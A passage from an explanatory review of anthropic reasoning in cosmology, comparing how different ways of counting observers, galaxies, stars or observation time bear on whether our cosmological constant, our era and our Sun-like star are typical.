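Garriga and Vilenkin nevertheless calculate that the evidence favours the multiverse over such a theory by at least 10^60 to one. They get this number by treating Λ as something to explain, so they also set aside the old upper limit. Their rival theory says that Λ just happens to have the value it has. It makes every value equally likely up to Λ_SUSY, the value suggested by supersymmetry, a hypothetical symmetry between two classes of particles. The rival's probability density is 1/Λ_SUSY everywhere in this range. Dividing the two densities at the observed value Λ_obs gives

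(√π / Λ₁) × erfc[(Λ_obs/Λ₁)^(1/3)] × Λ_SUSY ≈ 0.2 × Λ_SUSY/Λ_obs

The galaxy calculation contributes only the factor of 0.2 to the ratio. The rest comes from the rival's flat prior, which spreads its probability over a range at least 10^60 times the value we observe.

A rival theory that instead gave equal probability to each of 120 powers of ten, with our value among them, would do much better. Its density at our value would be about 0.0036/Λ_obs, and the ratio in favor of the multiverse would drop from 10^60 to about 50. Garriga and Vilenkin reject this kind of distribution for the multiverse because Λ is the sum of very large positive and negative contributions, and closer cancellations between them should be rarer. That is a good reason if nothing makes the contributions cancel, but someone who expects physicists to discover a law that makes them cancel would not accept it. Sorini, Peacock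 and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, mention a proposed modification of gravity that gives almost exactly the observed amount of dark energy. A theory that spread its probability evenly over values within 10% of ours would be favored over the multiverse by about 25 to one.

Garriga and Vilenkin also treat the two sides differently by taking the existence of observers into account only for the multiverse. Sorini and colleagues point out that the calculation is the same whether the other universes exist or merely could have existed. A believer in one universe can therefore also ask which values are likely given that observers exist, and she will get the same curve, which makes the ratio 1. But she has to accept that it was extremely unlikely for any observers to exist, whereas in a large enough multiverse it was practically certain.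 So the factor of 10^60 mostly measures how unlikely observers are in a single universe with a flat prior. Under full indexical conditioning this counts in favour of the multiverse, because that rule favours theories on which at least one observer was likely to exist, but it doesn't help to show that our value is typical.

### Counting observations instead of galaxies

Whether our value is typical depends heavily on what we count. In *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda* (2006), Starkman and Trotta kept the flat prior but weighted each universe by the largest number of observations its inhabitants could ever make.

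Every observation uses some energy. If Λ is small, observers have longer to collect matter and energy before the expansion carries them out of reach. The universe also eventually gets colder, which lowers the minimum energy for an observation. For small values of Λ, the maximum number of observations is proportional to 1/Λ, so if Λ is ten times smaller, the maximum is ten times larger.

With a flat prior, this weighting gives every tenfold range of values the same probability, however close to zero, so the total is infinite unless there is a smallest possible value. Starkman and Trotta use the estimated number of variants of string theory to set this minimum at about 10^-377 times our value. Nearly all the probability then goes to constants far smaller than ours, and the chance of observing one at least as large as ours is about one in 100,000. If intelligent life typically takes ten times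 as long to appear as it did here, the chance falls to about four in a trillion.

Starkman and Trotta claim only that their weighting is no worse than counting galaxies, and they conclude that anthropic reasoning can't explain Λ. This seems too pessimistic. Their method counts the observations that a civilization could make if it saved its energy until the universe was as cold as it would ever be. If our observations were typical of those, we should expect to be living in that distant future, and we aren't. This gives us a reason, independent of Λ, to reject their weighting, much as the youngness paradox gave physicists a reason to reject the proper-time cutoff. The result also depends on the assumed minimum value of Λ. If that minimum were a billionth of our value, the chance would rise to about 3 in 10,000. But Starkman and Trotta are right that a physicist who chooses a weighting because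 it gives the right value for Λ can't then present that value as a success.

### Counting stars

Sorini and colleagues assume that observers are proportional to stars. They modeled star formation far into the future and calculated what fraction of ordinary matter ever turns into stars, for cosmological constants from zero to 100,000 times ours. The fraction is highest, at about 27%, for values from a hundredth of ours up to ours. With a smaller constant, galaxies keep merging into larger and more diffuse systems, where gas cools slowly and forms fewer stars. With a larger one, fewer galaxies form.

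Our universe is close to the best possible one for making stars, but this doesn't help the anthropic explanation, because with a flat prior most observers see a much larger Λ than ours. The fraction falls slowly as Λ increases, and drops below 5% only when Λ is more than 100 times our value. The range from 100 to 200 times our value contains a hundred times as many universes as the range from zero to our value. Each makes fewer stars, but together they make far more. The median observer sees a Λ 539 times ours, and only 0.5% see one as small as ours or smaller.

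Part of the disagreement with Garriga and Vilenkin probably comes from small galaxies. Under Garriga and Vilenkin's formula, practically no matter ends up in large galaxies when the constant is 100 times ours. Sorini and colleagues, however, count stars in galaxies of a wide range of sizes, including stars that form in the very distant future. If observers need large galaxies, counting every star overestimates how many observers live with a large constant.

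| What the calculation counts | Share with a constant no larger than ours |
|---|---|
| Matter in large galaxies (Garriga and Vilenkin) | 28% |
| Stars, with a flat prior on Λ (Sorini and colleagues) | 0.5% |
| Stars, with a prior that favours small Λ (Sorini and colleagues) | 39% |
| Possible observations (Starkman and Trotta) | More than 99.99% |

The third row relies on Λ being proportional to the fourth power of the energy scale of empty space. If all values of that energy scale are equally likely, small values of Λ become more common and ours is typical again. Sorini and colleagues know of no good reason to choose this prior, and it doesn't work if Λ can be negative. They conclude that either there is no multiverse, or other constants vary as well as Λ, or one of their assumptions is wrong. Their model doesn't explicitly include the energy that giant black holes release, which might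 reduce star formation in universes with a large Λ and so make ours less unusual. *Modelling the expulsion of baryons from haloes* (2026) extends this work by calculating how exploding stars drive gas out of galaxies when Λ varies.

A result of 0.5% is a problem for the third prediction but doesn't refute it, since one observer in 200 would see a constant this small. The comparison with Garriga and Vilenkin's rival theory is not a good test of whether our value is generic, because it hardly changes when our value goes from ordinary to rare. With a result of 0.5%, the factor of 0.2 in their ratio becomes about 0.005, so a ratio of 10^60 would still be more than 10^58.

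The star-formation model is also relevant to a second coincidence, that we live at about the time when dark energy overtook matter. Sorini and colleagues find that 32% of all the stars that will ever form already exist, so we live at an ordinary time for our universe. But in a universe with a cosmological constant 100 times ours, it would take about 20 billion years for half the stars to form, and by then dark energy would be some 10^14 times denser than matter. Living when stars are common therefore doesn't generally mean living near the time when dark energy overtakes matter.

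### If dark energy is changing

All these calculations assume that the energy of empty space is constant. Huang (2026), in *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, finds that current data disfavour this at 2.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but well short of a discovery. In Huang's alternative, the true constant is negative, which seems to fit string theory better than a positive one. A field of extremely light particles called axions adds positive energy, which declines over time. The total is positive now and makes the universe's expansion accelerate, but it will eventually become negative and the universe will collapse.

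Huang thinks it is hopeless to count observers in other universes, and instead weights each universe by how long observers could exist in it. This period starts when matter has clumped enough to form large galaxies and ends when the field's energy no longer outweighs the negative constant. It typically lasts a few tens of billions of years. Huang calculates that at a random moment in these periods, there is about a 40% chance that matter makes up between 10% and 90% of the universe's energy. In our universe it makes up about 30%, so finding comparable amounts of matter and dark energy is not very surprising.

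This weighting avoids some guesses about biology, but it isn't what Tegmark's argument calls for, because a universe with a single observer at any time would count as much as one with trillions. The assumptions about the axion matter too. *Why w ≠ -1?* (2025) studied the same combination and assumed that observers see an accelerating universe. Without that assumption, or if the constant can also have any positive value, the existence of observers no longer sets a lower limit on the axion's mass.

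Unlike the explanation of Λ, Huang's model predicts something astronomers haven't yet measured well. Dark energy should be changing at a moderate rate, since a very slow change would require a special starting point and a fast one would leave little time for observers. The data mildly favour a moderate rate over a slow one, and better measurements of the expansion could test this more decisively. Confirming the prediction would mainly support the combination of a negative constant and an axion rather than the multiverse, because someone who believed in only one universe could propose the same combination.

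### Civilizations much larger than ours

In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), Olum argued that we already know of one respect in which we are not typical. If the universe is infinite, some civilizations must have spread across their galaxies. A galaxy like ours might have a billion planets suitable for colonies. With ten billion people on each, the total would be 10^19, a billion times Earth's population. Even if only 10% of civilizations grow this large, we are among the roughly one in 100 million observers who don't live in one of them.

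The problem gets worse if a few civilizations spread to other galaxies or capture most of their stars' energy. Including future people also makes it worse, because large civilizations keep growing.

We could avoid the conflict by treating ourselves as a typical civilization instead of as typical individuals, since 90% of civilizations are small in this example. Olum replies with an experiment that has equal numbers of groups of ten and groups of 1,000. If you received an invitation to take part, you should expect to be in a large group, because 99% of the participants are. Discussing the question with the rest of your group wouldn't change this.

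Another possibility is that almost no civilizations become large, but the fraction that do would have to be around one in a billion or less. No single danger seems likely to stop all the other civilizations. Olum suggests that several obstacles might combine. For example, only one civilization in ten might survive nuclear war, and only one in ten of those might survive later technologies. Nine such obstacles would be enough. He considers this something of a stretch but perhaps the best explanation available. *Defining Civilization utilizing Anthropic Reasoning* also keeps the assumption that we are typical, and attributes the problem to our theories of the universe, our beliefs about colonization or the use of theoretical observers. *Too Early?* connects the problem to Fermi's paradox, the question of why we see no sign of other civilizations if there are so many.

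The argument has the same structure as Hartle and Srednicki's Jovian example, with galactic civilizations in place of Jupiter's inhabitants. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption can again avoid concluding that galactic civilizations are rare, but the assumption only helps her choose between theories. If she is already confident that such civilizations exist and are fairly common, she must accept that only one observer in 100 million is in her position, and the third prediction fails for the class of all observers. It can still hold for a narrower class, such as observers whose civilizations haven't left their home planet, but then it doesn't explain why we belong to that class.

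### Why we orbit a Sun-like star

About three quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, also called M-dwarfs, which are small, dim and extremely long-lived. Many have rocky planets at a suitable temperature for life, yet we orbit a larger, yellowish star. We also live in roughly the first 0.1% of the ten trillion years or so that stars, mostly red dwarfs, will shine.

Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, asks whether this could be luck. He simulates the births and deaths of a million stars and counts how many could host observers at each time, assuming that observers take at least three billion years to develop. He considers two alternatives to luck, that stars below some minimum mass never produce observers and that planets become unsuitable for observers long before their stars die. The data favour explanations of this kind over luck by a factor of about 1,600. The second explanation isn't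 enough by itself, so at least some of the smallest stars must lack observers. When he allows for both effects, the minimum mass is probably above 0.45 times the mass of the Sun, which excludes about three quarters of all stars.

This is the third prediction in reverse. Kipping assumes that we are generic and infers what other observers must be like, rather than concluding that we aren't generic. The factor of 1,600 may overstate the evidence, because he chose these two facts for being unusual. Most people could find two unusual facts about themselves and calculate a small probability for the combination.

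Brewer and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion with full indexical conditioning. If N_G observers live around Sun-like stars and N_M around red dwarfs, the probability of our being where we are is proportional to

N_G / (N_G + N_M)

This counts against theories in which nearly all observers live around red dwarfs. If 99 observers live around red dwarfs for every one around a Sun-like star, the fraction is 1/100. But if the two groups are equal it is 1/2, so red dwarfs could easily have as many observers as stars like the Sun. Most of the observers around red dwarfs could still be in the future, because our early date is little evidence of when they live unless we think that life follows a similar timetable around both kinds of star.

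The formula also counts individuals rather than civilizations. Suppose red dwarfs have 100 civilizations with a billion members each, and Sun-like stars have ten civilizations with ten billion members each. Ten out of eleven civilizations would orbit red dwarfs, but half of all individuals would live around Sun-like stars, so our location would be no surprise. We might be here only because planets like ours support larger populations.

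Astronomers could check these conclusions by searching for life around red dwarfs. Finding microbes there wouldn't contradict Kipping, who allows that simple life could exist around small stars, but finding a technological civilization around a very small star would.
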